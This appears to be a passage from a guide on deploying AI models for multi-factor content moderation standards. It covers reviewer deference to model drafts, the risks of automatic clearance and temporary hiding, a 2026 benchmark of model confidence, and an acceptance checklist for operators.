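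Suppose reviewers working alone are right 85% of the time. When they can see the model's draft, they are right 95% of the time if the draft is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. If 90% of drafts are right, the reviewers' accuracy rises to 91.5%. If the model settles the easy cases itself and passes on only hard ones, perhaps 70% of the drafts reviewers see are right, and their accuracy is 84.5%, slightly worse than without any help. Letting the model settle easy cases therefore saves more labour, but it also makes reviewers' deference to the drafts more harmful.

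A tester can measure how much reviewers defer to the model by giving them posts with known expert labels and showing the model's draft to only half of the reviewers. The tester then compares the two groups on the posts where the draft is wrong. For a standard with several factors, the tester should make this comparison for each factor, since a reviewer may readily correct a draft on content and form but have no independent view of how likely harm is.

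Reviewers who see mostly wrong flags may get into the habit of clearing everything. Adding known violations to the queue would reveal this. Tonneau and colleagues put four known examples into every batch of 2,500 tweets, two of them hate speech, and sent the whole batch back if a labeller missed one.

The safest design hides the model's verdict until the reviewer has given their own, and sends disagreements to another person. This costs more, but it treats neither the model nor the reviewer as the authority. When researchers at Google reread 100 disagreements about hate speech, they sided with the model in 49 and the human rater in 43, and lacked the context to decide the other 8. They weren't trained raters, so these counts are only a rough guide.

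### Clearing posts and condemning them

A post violates a strict multi-factor standard only if it meets every factor, so a model that sees only the text can often clear posts safely. For example, a recipe doesn't attack anyone, regardless of who wrote it. But the same model can't establish incitement under the Rabat threshold test, however high its score, because the test also considers the speaker and the context.

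Automatic clearance can let harmful posts through. A model may not recognize that a coded word like "madoadoa" targets a group, and the Newcastle post's caption looked harmless without the context of the riots. When unrest breaks out, an operator should stop automatically clearing posts on related subjects and send them to people who know the area.

People can't always review a post before it causes harm, so the operator may want the model to hide it until somebody has read it. Hiding a post temporarily requires less precision than removing it, but it still restricts permitted speech. At a precision of 23%, the model would hide more than three permitted posts for every violation. Temporary hiding makes sense for explicit calls to violence during a crisis, provided that someone reviews each post within hours.

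*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on separating clear cases from doubtful ones. Mazzoni and Failla tested the decision models Jev and Laya, measuring how many verdicts had a stated confidence of at least 0.8 and how accurate those verdicts were. Jev's confidence was useful for choosing posts for human review on several of the five benchmarks, though it didn't consistently match its accuracy. Laya's was less useful for finding errors. The test sets don't resemble a feed, since one consists mostly of violations of Facebook's hate speech policy and the version of HateXplain they used leaves out the hateful posts. An operator therefore has to measure on its own queue how many verdicts reach 0.8 and how accurate they are, separately for removals and clearances.

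### Acceptance checklist

An operator should put a model to work on a multi-factor standard only if it can answer yes to each of these:

- Did someone write down the arrangement, the lowest acceptable recall and the lowest acceptable precision before seeing the results?
- Do the test posts come from the queue where the model will work, with expert labels?
- Does precision meet the minimum at that queue's base rate, even at the pessimistic end of the plausible range?
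- Does the model also meet the minimum on borderline cases, and in each language and for each target group it will handle?
- Does it receive facts about the speaker, the audience and recent events, and pass the post on when they are missing?
- Do reviewers correct most of its wrong drafts when they don't know which ones are wrong?
- Does a person who hasn't seen the case before decide appeals?
- Do people regularly read a sample of the posts it clears?
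- Will the operator rerun the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the policy changes, and can it return the whole queue to human review in the meantime?
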